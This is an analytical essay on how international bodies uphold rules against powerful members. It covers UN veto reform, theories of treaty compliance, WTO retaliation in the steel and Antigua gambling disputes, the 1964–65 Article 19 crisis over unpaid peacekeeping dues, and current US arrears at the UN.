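Changing the veto itself would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members. Reformers have therefore tried to persuade those members to use the veto less. In 2012 five small states, including Switzerland and Singapore, proposed that permanent members explain their vetoes and stop using them against efforts to end genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The sponsors withdrew the draft after the permanent members strongly opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority.

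Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. A group of states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against credible draft resolutions aimed at stopping such crimes, and 130 UN members now support it. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 members support that proposal. Among the permanent members, only Britain and France support the code, and only France supports the veto proposal. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989. China, Russia and the United States, whose restraint would make a difference, have signed neither pledge.

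On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, without a vote. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already dealing with the same situation in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the resolution invites the Security Council to send a report beforehand. Eighty-three states sponsored it, including Britain, France and the United States. Security Council Report suggests that the Americans had little to lose, because the Assembly already discussed Israel so often.

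The resolution has made it harder to cast a veto quietly. By early 2026, every permanent member that had cast a veto had spoken in the debate that followed, although the resolution does not require them to defend their vetoes. Elected Council members and other states have also used these debates to criticise those members publicly.

It is much harder to show that the debates have changed what permanent members do. According to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026), permanent members blocked texts on 20 occasions after the resolution passed. The Assembly held debates under the resolution in 14 of these cases and took up the other six in emergency sessions. None of the 14 debates led to a further resolution. The emergency sessions achieved more. At one in November 2022, the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and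 the Council of Europe created it six months later.

The same table lists three vetoed texts or sets of amendments in the last eight months of 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024, three in 2025 and one in the first eight months of 2026. If the debates caused the recent fall, the earlier rise still needs explaining. Nine of the 20 cases concerned the war in Gaza, so the course of that war probably explains more than the debates do. Governments may also have stopped proposing drafts they expected to fail. Vetoes have continued since August. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) describes how China and Russia blocked a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran.

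On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the UN mission in Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls, and made autonomy under Morocco the only basis for talks. According to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, the American draft won 11 votes, and a Russian draft to renew the mission unchanged won three, with the United States voting against. The mission closed after 35 years. Claude's defence does not fit this veto well, because the UN had already shown it could run the mission without provoking a great power. But Russia was willing to keep the mission, and the dispute was over the political terms the United States had attached to it.

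The United States, Britain and France criticised Russia when the Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November (Le Site Info, *Sahara marocain*, 2026), but the debate could not reverse the vote. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. The Assembly has created peace operations before, but it cannot order a state to accept one. It would need the consent of whoever controls the territory, which in most of Western Sahara is Morocco.

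## The case for seeking compliance without central punishment

An international body might be able to uphold its rules without confronting a great power itself. People who debate whether to punish a powerful member usually assume that it broke the rule on purpose and that the body must do the punishing. But Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, thought that most breaches are not deliberate, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the member that the breach has hurt.

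### Why states break their promises

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) treated deliberate breaches as rare, even though Abram Chayes had dealt with one when he argued Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove this by counting. Iraq, for example, had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and they saw no sensible way to score that record.

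"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) proposes the working assumption that governments generally tend to comply with their treaties, and gives three reasons why this is plausible. Officials save effort by following a settled rule instead of reconsidering it every month. Governments also help write the treaties they sign, so a treaty already reflects much of what they want. And they would hardly spend years arguing over the wording if they did not expect it to bind them.

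On this view, most breaches occur because the text is unclear, a government lacks the capacity to comply, or compliance takes time, rather than because a government is defiant. The trade agreement that preceded the WTO prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration got Japanese steelmakers to accept nominally voluntary limits on their American sales, and lawyers could argue about whether that was a breach. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. Other commitments, such as cutting pollution from power stations, take years to carry out.

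Sanctions would not help a government that cannot measure its use of refrigerants. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended better procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help, and regular reporting so members can see what others are doing. They also thought a treaty could survive considerable disobedience, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. In their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, they argued that the main pressure on states comes from their need to remain in good standing in the organisations that manage the world's common affairs.

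Chayes and Chayes's best example of a deliberate breach by a great power is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. American officials disputed this for years, until the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes say that constant questioning eliminates a government's excuses until it must comply or defy the rule openly, which they call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

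The radar dispute is weaker evidence for persuasion than it appears, because the United States had linked progress on other arms agreements to it, so the Soviet Union stood to lose something it wanted. Japan's acceptance of the 1989 ban on trading ivory also followed pressure. The United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and members of the treaty that banned the trade had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Still, the missile treaty stayed in force throughout the radar dispute, and the United States never seriously tried to withdraw. Those who would spare great powers from punishment hope to keep them in a treaty even while one is breaking it. That happened here, and the Soviet breach also ended.

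### Easy treaties and demanding ones

The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment is rare, but denied that this makes punishment unimportant. They imagined a school board member who suspects that music funding is a waste. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestra may have switched to easier music.

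Governments seldom sign a treaty that they expect members to keep breaking. Downs and his colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of what states would do under deep ones.

Their mathematical argument concerns treaties that each state would like to break if the others kept them. Suppose that a treaty is worth *L* a year to a state, and that cheating would bring a one-off gain *G* before the other members suspended the treaty for *T* years. If the state values each year at 95% of the year before, it will obey only if

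*G* ≤ *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^*T*).

A two-year suspension deters any cheating that gains less than about 1.85*L*. A ten-year suspension raises the limit to about 7.6*L*, and a permanent one raises it to 19*L*. More demanding treaties are worth more to their members, but in the model the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value. When two countries start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of a two-period suspension can support a 5% cut, but no suspension, however long, can support a cut of more than about 37%.

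Some of the evidence supports Downs and colleagues. They note that the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues also found breaches that confusion or poverty could not explain. Under the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War, for example, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced.

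Both sides cite the treaty on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. For more than twenty years, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and many captains ignored the limits. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy for officials to check. Downs and his colleagues point out that a port could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and that detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a port can hardly detain a ship for a discharge that nobody saw. But they suggest that inspection worked partly because ports could penalize violations.

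The critics have more trouble explaining the late Cold War, when the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons with almost no provision for punishment. Downs and his colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was turning into a different kind of state, so its old behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still defend enforcement because governments know how to impose a penalty but have little idea how to change Moscow's outlook.

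The two accounts give different advice about a powerful member that breaks a rule on purpose. Chayes and Chayes would have the body keep the treaty running, publish the facts and keep demanding reasons, expecting the member to back down eventually. They allow for coercion in the worst cases because they accept that a flagrant breach by a major member might cause a treaty to collapse. Downs and his colleagues would expect the breach to continue as long as the member gains more from it than it loses from the penalty. In their view, if no one can impose a large enough penalty, the other members should settle for a less demanding treaty or leave that state out.

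Nicaragua's case fits the second prediction better. By 1986 the Court had removed most of the ambiguity, and the United States could plainly have stopped arming the Contras, but it defied the judgment. Chayes and Chayes can still fairly say that we cannot learn from one open refusal how often governments quietly drop a plan because their lawyers could not defend it.

### Leaving retaliation to the injured member

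The WTO combines the two approaches. Its panels settle what an unclear rule means, and it gives the loser time to comply. If the loser still doesn't comply, the WTO allows the winner to retaliate. Under the earlier trade agreement, the losing government could block both the ruling and the retaliation, and members authorised retaliation only once in nearly half a century. Since 1995, rulings and requests to retaliate have been approved unless every member objects, including the winner.

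According to Downs and his colleagues, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation without waiting for permission in half of the cases it took to the old trade system between 1974 and 1994. Some scholars credit that pressure with persuading other governments to accept a stronger procedure, which those governments could then use against the United States.

A dispute can pass through six steps, shown here with the dates of Antigua's gambling case.

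| Step | Who decides | Antigua against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two governments | Antigua requested them in March 2003 |
| Ruling | A panel, then the Appellate Body if either side appeals | Antigua won, and won again on appeal in April 2005 |
| Deadline | The two governments, or an arbitrator if they disagree | 3 April 2006 |
| Check on compliance | The original panel, if possible | In March 2007 it found that the United States had not complied |
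| Size of the penalty | Arbitrators, if the loser disputes the winner's figure | $21 million a year, set in December 2007 |
| Permission to retaliate | The members, unless all of them object | January 2013 |

Even when the loser does not stall the process by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, the penalty may be too small to make it comply. Arbitrators match the penalty to the harm the winner suffers, but deterrence depends on what the loser gains from the breach. Suppose a ban is worth $500 million a year to the government that imposes it and costs a small exporter $21 million. The rules would limit retaliation to $21 million, so the government would keep the ban.

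Downs and his colleagues suggest that governments want penalties to be moderate. A leader knows that a powerful industry may demand protection during a recession, and that granting it will then be worth more to him than the goodwill of consumers. He therefore prefers penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that he can still cheat when he badly needs to.

### Steel, 2002 to 2003

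In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel, intending to keep them for three years. Trade rules permit such emergency tariffs if unforeseen developments have caused a damaging surge in imports. The European Union, Japan and six other members complained, and on 10 November 2003 the Appellate Body held that the United States had not justified its tariffs under those rules.

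The European Union had already prepared extra tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush had won by 537 votes in 2000 and would need again in 2004. The European Union could act faster than Antigua later did, because the agreement on emergency tariffs gives exporters a separate right to retaliate once a ruling has gone against the tariffs. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, less than four weeks after the ruling and days before the European tariffs were due to start.

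President George W. Bush said the steel tariffs had achieved their purpose. He had domestic reasons to end them, since American manufacturers that bought steel had been complaining about its price. But he ended them some fifteen months early, just before European retaliation was due to begin, so the threat probably determined at least the timing. The threat worked without being carried out, although the United States had by then protected its steelmakers for 21 months. WTO retaliation does not make up for past losses, so a government can break a rule for as long as a case lasts and avoid retaliation by stopping just before it begins.

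### Gambling, 2003 to the present

Isaac Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, reports in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (2009) that online gambling was Antigua's second-largest employer after tourism, with 1,900 workers in 2001. Antigua had about 69,500 people and an economy of $1.2 billion when he wrote. In 1998, American prosecutors began charging people who ran offshore betting sites. Antigua argued that the United States had promised in 1994 to open its market for "other recreational services", and that this included gambling.

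Much of the dispute looked like the kind of breach Chayes and Chayes describe. The American government said it had never meant to include gambling, and online casinos did not exist in 1994. The WTO panel had some sympathy but held that a member's private intentions could not change the meaning of the text. In May 2005 the United States told the other members that it would comply but needed time, according to the WTO's *Award of the Arbitrator* (2017). An arbitrator gave it eleven months and two weeks from the adoption of the ruling, as the WTO's *United States* (2007) records. The United States let the deadline pass without changing any of the laws at issue. By then the rule was clear and the United States was able to obey it, so the explanation from Downs and his colleagues fits the later years of the dispute better.

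Antigua asked to withhold $3.4 billion a year, nearly three times the size of its economy. The United States put Antigua's loss at $500,000. The arbitrators arrived at $21 million, and Wohl explains their calculation.

| Stage of the calculation | Estimate from gambling revenue | Estimate from revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua's yearly loss | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for competition from other suppliers | $164 million | $128 million |
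| Horse-race betting only (11%) | $18 million | $14 million |
| After adding growth in American demand | $23 million | $18 million |

The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded the result up. They had counted only losses from horse racing, which cut each estimate by almost nine tenths, because the Appellate Body had accepted that the United States could ban online gambling to protect public morals. The United States had failed only to show that the ban applied equally to American companies, some of which took bets on horse races online.

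Antigua also had to find a way to retaliate. The winner of a dispute should normally do so in the same area of trade, but Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO* (2013) explains that Antigua could do little to restrict American services without harming itself. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights, which would have let it, for example, sell American films or software without paying the owners. This was only the second time the WTO had allowed the remedy, and Hamann, in *Replacing slingshots with swords*, thought it might help small economies retaliate effectively against large ones.

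Antigua has hardly tested that hope. It waited until January 2013 to seek final permission to retaliate, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) found that it had still not done so in June 2014. Retaliating would have required new legislation, and Wohl warned that the suspension might be difficult and costly to manage. Antigua also had a good deal to lose from a quarrel, since tourism produced more than half of its income and a third of its tourists came from the United States. The U.S. Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists it as pending.

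In May 2007 the United States began withdrawing gambling from its trade commitments instead of changing its laws, the first time a member had responded to a ruling in this way. The rules allow a withdrawal if the member compensates those it affects, and the United States reached settlements with the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia, offering commitments on postal services, research, technical testing and warehousing. Officials at the Office of the US Trade Representative said that once the change was complete, the dispute would be "moot" and Antigua would have no basis for retaliating.

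### Whose complaints retaliation serves

The two cases ended differently mainly because the European Union buys so much from the United States that it could choose the products that would hurt an American president most. Antigua could not afford to retaliate. Mexico proposed in 2002 that members be allowed to sell their retaliation rights, so that a small country that won its case could transfer its claim to one with a large market. This would have helped Antigua collect, but the $21 million limit would still have been too low to make the United States open its gambling market.

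Some breaches cause no measurable loss to any other state. The Gambia brought the genocide case against Myanmar, but Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya had not reduced The Gambia's exports, so an arbitrator using the WTO's method would not have allowed The Gambia to withhold any trade concessions. The same problem would arise under safety rules whose breach endangers everyone slightly, so proposals to use market access as a penalty in an AI agreement could not simply copy the WTO's formula.

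Small states benefit when a large one shares their complaint. New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were also complainants in the steel case, and their steel exporters gained from the European threat when Bush lifted the tariffs. Antigua shared its complaint with the European Union and Japan until the United States settled separately with those two.

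## The dispute over unpaid peacekeeping bills, 1961–1965

Unpaid UN dues harm every member a little, so no single state can retaliate for its own losses, as the European Union could when American steel tariffs hurt its exporters. The main penalty is Article 19, under which a member two years behind on its dues has no vote in the General Assembly. In 1964 the United States demanded that penalty for the Soviet Union, and France would have been next. The UN has never come closer to penalising permanent members. Within a year the United States had dropped the demand and claimed a right to withhold payments itself.

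### Who had to pay for Suez and the Congo

In November 1956 the Assembly sent a force to Egypt to supervise a ceasefire after the Suez invasion. In July 1960 the Security Council sent another to the newly independent Congo, where Belgian troops had intervened. The Assembly charged the cost of both to all UN members, in accounts separate from the regular budget.

The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN's Suez and Congo peacekeeping forces. It owed $52.6 million for the two when the General Assembly met in December 1964, Time magazine reported. France owed less because it had paid for the Suez force and refused to pay only for the Congo force.

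The Soviet Union and France could afford the money, but they denied that the Assembly could make them pay it. The Soviet Union argued that the Charter leaves action on peace and security to the Security Council, and that the Assembly can only discuss such matters and make recommendations, which no member has to pay for. If a majority in the Assembly could send troops that the Soviet Union opposed and then bill it for them, the veto would also protect much less than the great powers had expected in 1945, when they said that no permanent member should have to act on a decision it had not agreed to. The argument was weaker for the Congo, because the Soviet Union had voted for that force in the Council. It turned against the operation in September 1960, after the Congo's president dismissed Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister the Soviet Union backed.

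The United States relied on Article 17, which requires members to pay and has no exception for peacekeeping. It also pointed out that Article 24 gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which implies that other organs have some.

### The Court's opinion

On 20 December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the two forces were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. The Court said yes on 20 July 1962, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, by nine votes to five, with the Soviet and French judges in the minority.

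The majority agreed with the Soviet Union that only the Council can order coercion against a state. But these forces had entered with the host governments' consent, so the Assembly could organise and pay for such operations. The judges asked whether the spending served the UN's purposes, and keeping the peace is the first purpose in the Charter. They added that an expense could still count as the UN's even if the wrong organ had authorised it, much as a company may have to pay for what its agent bought without permission.

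The opinion was only advisory, and the Assembly had not asked about Article 19. On 19 December 1962 the Assembly voted to accept the opinion by 76 to 17, with 8 abstentions. Jordan had proposed that it merely "take note" of the opinion, so that the peacekeeping debts would not count towards the two-year limit. According to Bell, in *A Legal Analysis of Article 19 of the United Nations Charter*, the members rejected that wording by 68 to 28, with 14 abstentions, so they knew that accepting the opinion meant counting those debts.

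The Soviet Union also argued that, even if it owed the money, a member could lose its vote only if two thirds of the Assembly decided so. With 115 members, 39 could have blocked the penalty. Bell, who published his article during the crisis, thought the Charter's text contradicted this argument. Article 19 provides that a debtor "shall have no vote", and then that the Assembly may "permit" it to vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. This permission would be unnecessary if the debtor still had its vote. The official summary from the San Francisco conference also treated the loss as automatic. The Charter does require a two-thirds vote to suspend a member's rights, but Bell read that as a reference to Article 5, the harsher penalty for states facing Security Council action.

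Practice also supported Bell. Ten members were over the arrears limit shortly before a special session of the Assembly in May 1963. Nine paid enough to get back under it before the session opened, including Hungary and Cuba, whose debts included charges for Suez and the Congo. Haiti, the tenth, paid before its delegates attended a meeting. The rule had therefore worked on two Soviet allies without a vote. Applying it to the Soviet Union would require a presiding officer willing to ignore a superpower's vote and a majority willing to back him.

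### A session without votes

The State Department's Office of the Historian later published many of the American papers on the dispute in *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*. According to the editors' summary, the Johnson administration believed in 1964 that invoking Article 19 might paralyse the UN, while letting the debts stand might leave it unable to pay for peacekeeping, and the administration chose confrontation.

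The United States also threatened to cut its contributions drastically if the Assembly refused to apply the rule. Those contributions then made up 37% of the UN's whole operating budget. The Soviet government replied that a penalty would make it "face the necessity of reviewing its attitude toward the United Nations". This was not quite a threat to leave, but Time magazine reported that other delegations were terrified of a walkout.

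The other members now risked losing Soviet cooperation if they applied the rule and American money if they did not. The United States paid far more than the Soviet Union. To avoid having to choose, a working group of 21 states, and then a committee of four, proposed a voluntary fund to which the Soviet Union could contribute without admitting that it owed anything.

On 30 November 1964, the day before the Assembly opened, Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, over lunch at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records them arguing over whether the Assembly should vote at all. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, had suggested that it hold no votes for the time being and settle urgent business, such as electing its president, if nobody objected. Rusk wanted this because a Soviet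 vote, cast in spite of the Court's opinion, would weaken the American position. Gromyko answered that a ban on voting favoured the American side, since it made sense only if the Soviet vote was in doubt. He offered to let a committee study peacekeeping while the Assembly worked normally, or to accept a special fund that Afghanistan and other Asian states had proposed. He said that an Assembly that put its political business aside would be a "disassembly". Both men said their governments did not want a confrontation.

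The Assembly followed Thant's plan. It chose Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana as president and admitted new members without a ballot. It could do little that anyone opposed, because the dispute over a rule meant to take away a debtor's vote had stopped every member from voting. Britain's ambassador, Lord Caradon, later called the session a "vast voteless wilderness".

On 18 February 1965 Albania, then one of the most radical communist states, forced a vote in the Assembly. The United States did not object, treating the vote as a procedural matter that did not bear on Article 19. The Assembly then set up a committee of 33 states to review peacekeeping and its finances, and adjourned.

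### Washington looks for a way out

By then the Americans were divided. Adlai Stevenson, their ambassador to the UN, had warned that an inflexible line might destroy an organisation the United States had created. A similar warning from Ralph Bunche, an American who was one of Thant's deputies, reached President Lyndon Johnson. In the Office of the Historian's *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and the Representative to the United Nations*, from early February, Johnson calls Bunche's memo "very distressing". Stevenson told Johnson in the call that he would have accepted a Soviet payment of about $15 million and let the matter rest until September, without giving up the American legal position, but had found no support for this at the State Department.

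While demanding that the Soviet Union pay its compulsory dues, the administration was also using its own voluntary contributions to bargain. It delayed its 1965 pledge of up to $60 million to two UN development programmes while it waited to see how the crisis went. After the Assembly adjourned, Rusk recommended releasing the pledge in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, because further delay would disrupt projects already under way. He thought the United States had made the point that nobody should take it for granted.

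That spring, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, considered what to do if the Soviet Union did not pay enough. He guessed that it would wait until the last minute and then give $10 or $15 million, between a fifth and a third of its debt. That would not satisfy the United States, but it might persuade many governments that the "reasonable" Russians should keep their vote. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* reported that most officials now opposed forcing a confrontation, which the United States "well might lose". The alternative was for the United States to say that the decision belonged to the Assembly and that it hoped the Assembly would apply the rule, and to draw its own conclusions if the Assembly did not.

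Bundy thought the administration could defend this at home by arguing that ruining the UN over a few million dollars made no sense. It could also argue that the outcome "may have a silver lining", because the United States too might one day want to refuse to pay for a peacekeeping operation. The idea of claiming the Soviet exemption for the United States had therefore come up within the administration months before anyone announced it.

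In early July, Rusk and Stevenson told Johnson that the Assembly would no longer support the American position, even though it had accepted the Court's opinion by a large majority. Canada's prime minister, Lester Pearson, who had proposed the Suez force in 1956, had said that Canada could not back the United States on Article 19. Britain wanted to go even further towards excusing the debtors. In his July *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Rusk therefore recommended letting the Assembly resume normal business on the understanding that the United States could also refuse to pay for major activities it opposed. The Soviet and French debts would stay on the books, though he did not expect the Assembly to collect them.

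Rusk also advised against putting Article 19 to a vote. The Assembly would probably have adopted wording that excused the two debtors without admitting that it had weakened its power to tax. With no vote, the United States could conclude for itself that the power had been weakened. Rusk thought this would make the retreat easier for Congress to accept, and would protect the United States if African and Asian states, by then a majority, combined to send it bills it disliked. In his memorandum, he wrote much more about these advantages than about whether other states would now stop paying.

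In his July plan, he still promised to protect the regular budget. But in August he told the British ambassador, Sir Patrick Dean, that the new freedom to refuse payment would cover every kind of UN operation, including a costly trade and development programme, if members voted for one. According to Judd's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that if the Soviet Union and France could refuse to pay for what they disliked, the United States wanted the same privilege.

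### Goldberg's statement and the consensus

Stevenson died in London on 14 July 1965. Johnson replaced him with Arthur Goldberg, a Supreme Court justice, who won Congress's agreement to the change of policy and announced it to the 33-member committee on 16 August. The United Nations' catalogue entry for film of that day, *Special Committee on Peace-Keeping Operations 15th Meeting* (2020), describes Goldberg listening to a Soviet delegate speak.

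Goldberg said that the United States still believed Article 19 applied, but recognised that the Assembly was not prepared to enforce it. He said that if any member could exempt itself from sharing the cost of some UN activities, the United States reserved the option to do the same where it saw strong and compelling reasons, because there could be no double standard. He also asked the other members to keep sharing costs in practice, and said that his government would not accept that one state's refusal could prevent peacekeeping.

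On 1 September the Assembly adopted the committee's consensus, which appears in the United Nations' *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965). It provided that the Assembly would work normally, that nobody would raise Article 19 over the Suez and Congo forces, and that members would make up the shortfall with voluntary contributions, including substantial ones from the highly developed countries. The consensus left each side's legal position unchanged. It covered only those two operations, so Article 19 remained in force for everything else.

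Albania's delegate called this an American defeat, but complained that the reservation about legal positions would allow the United States to start the same quarrel again. The reservation did preserve the American argument, but it also preserved the Soviet one and Goldberg's claim to an exemption.

The voluntary contributions came in slowly. When Gordon Chase, a White House aide, reviewed the fund in late 1965, Thant said he needed about $100 million and had collected $28 million. In *Memorandum From Gordon Chase of the National Security Council Staff*, Chase wrote that the United States had done its part "when we caved on Article 19" and was not thinking of giving more. He thought the Soviet Union might pay $15 million, and that other governments were waiting to see whether it would. Both sides had agreed to the fund, but each was waiting for the other to pay. Chase also doubted Thant's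 figures and thought the UN's finances had been much worse in the past.

### Whether the retreat saved the UN

One defense of the retreat is that the United States had lost support. Even Canada would not have voted with it, so a vote might well have ended with the Assembly openly refusing to apply its own rule. If the United States had won, the Soviet Union might have walked out, as it did from the Security Council in 1950. The amount at stake was also tiny, and few people would have given up Soviet membership in the middle of the Cold War for $52.6 million.

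But the American papers contain little evidence that the Soviet Union was about to leave. Its warning was vague, and Gromyko spent his lunch with Rusk looking for a compromise. Losing its Assembly vote would not have affected its veto in the Security Council, which was its main protection. Hungary and Cuba had paid in 1963 to keep their votes, which suggests that the Soviet bloc valued them.

The US retreat plainly reduced the obvious danger that the Assembly would go on doing almost nothing. But the United States had insisted on the ban on voting, so it was partly rescuing the UN from American tactics. Stevenson's plan to take $15 million and argue about the rest would have ended the deadlock sooner. It would also have got some money from the Soviet Union without the United States announcing that it might stop paying too.

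### Consent before the bill

In November 1965, Goldberg accepted as an interim measure an Irish proposal to let permanent members opt out of paying for a peacekeeping operation, while the permanent members that stayed in would pay more (United Nations, *Special Political Committee, 465th Meeting*, 1965). Those who think that 1965 ended compulsory payment by great powers can cite this. Goldberg worried that one country might then have to cover half the cost of a force, when American law did not let him accept more than a third. Norway did not object to opting out, but warned against relying on voluntary money alone. The UN force in Cyprus, which did rely on it, was about $7 million short at the time.

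In 1973 the Assembly again charged all members for a new force in Egypt, with a larger share for the permanent members, and it still pays for most peacekeeping this way. But the Soviet Union, which had lost the legal argument in 1962, still got much of what it wanted, because the Security Council has authorised every armed peacekeeping force since 1965. A permanent member can veto a force it does not want to pay for, and seldom gets a bill for one it opposed.

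Payment therefore remained formally compulsory for operations to which the great powers had consented. But consent may not be enough to make those powers pay. The United States has voted for nearly all the peacekeeping missions on which it now owes money.

### American withholding since 1980

The United States did not use its new freedom to withhold compulsory dues until 1980, fifteen years after Goldberg spoke, according to Eugene Chen, an independent analyst of UN finances. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (casquebleu, 2025), published in Chen's newsletter, distinguishes conditional withholding, where the United States will pay if the UN does something, from unconditional withholding.

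In 1985 Congress voted that the United States would pay only 20% of the UN budget, instead of the 25% it owed, unless large contributors got votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal voting but agreed in December 1986 to seek consensus on the budget's size, which gave the largest payers something close to a veto. In 1999 the United States was again close to losing its vote, and Congress offered $926 million of back dues if the UN lowered the American share. A year later the Assembly cut that share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

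Withholding got results in both cases. Goldberg's exemption was for activities that the United States strongly opposed, but Congress withheld dues to change how the UN ran its finances and how much the United States owed. Congress might well have done this even if Goldberg had never spoken, since it controls American spending and many of its members disliked the UN for other reasons. His statement at least made it harder for other governments to say that the United States had broken a principle it had upheld in 1964.

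The 25% cap on peacekeeping payments has added to the debt more gradually. Congress often waived it until 2017. By 2025 the cap alone had produced more than $1 billion in arrears, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Under the present peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the cap leaves about $59 million of the American share unpaid each year. At that rate, the United States would take about seventy years to reach the Article 19 limit if it paid everything else. It came to risk reaching the limit because it also stopped paying much larger sums. China Daily (2026) reported that the UN's spokesman had confirmed that the United States had not paid its dues in 2025.

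### Small debtors and the American one

By January 2026, Venezuela had lost its Assembly vote over a far smaller debt than the nearly $2.2 billion that the United States owed to the regular budget, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States kept its vote because it had not yet reached its limit under Article 19, which compares each member's debt with its own bills for two years. Venezuela's bills are a small fraction of America's, so its limit is much lower. Applying the same rule to both countries therefore produced a result that looks like selective enforcement, meaning the punishment of weak members for breaches that strong ones commit freely.

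The UN has applied the rule to poorer members fairly mechanically. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 and said American sanctions had made it hard to send the money. It regained its vote that month, when South Korea paid about $18 million from frozen Iranian funds. The Assembly has also excused members that could not pay. In 2023, for example, it let the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia keep voting.

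The United States would have trouble claiming that exception. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, said in 2026 that one member accounted for a disproportionate share of the unpaid dues "despite having the capacity to pay" (United Nations, 2026). The Soviet Union and France could also afford to pay in 1964. Article 19 has been applied unequally because the Assembly spared these two members, which had reached the limit or were about to, even though neither claimed to be unable to pay.

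### When the United States would reach the limit

Chen warned in 2025 that American arrears might exceed $5.3 billion by the end of 2026, in which case the United States would lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid roughly $1 billion. After the United States paid $725 million in September, and another $102 million for peacekeeping, a UN spokesman said it was "no longer in jeopardy" for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*.

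The United States could therefore now lose its vote on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. A rough calculation of how much it would have to pay before then starts from the debt that Legis1 reports for 30 September 2026 and assumes that the UN's budgets and the American shares stay the same.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| American arrears on 30 September 2026 | 4.26 |
| Added by a year's regular dues (22% of 3.45) | 0.76 |
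| Added by a year's peacekeeping dues (26.15% of 5.1) | 1.33 |
| Debt at the end of 2027 if it pays nothing more | 6.35 |
| Article 19 limit (two years' dues) | 4.19 |
| Payment needed to get down to the limit | 2.16 |

The result is about a year's dues, as Chen also concluded, because a member that owes almost two years' dues can keep its vote only by paying each new year's bill in full or nearly so. Article 19 lets a rich member put off two years of payments indefinitely, but the member must then pay at the normal rate or lose its vote.

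Compulsory payment has therefore not ended, even for the United States. The September payment shows that the limit can still get a government with little sympathy for the UN to pay, though that government had also attached conditions about reform. Most other members pay without being near the limit. By 30 September 2026, 141 members had paid their regular dues in full, five more than a year earlier, while one state owed over 90% of the unpaid amount, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

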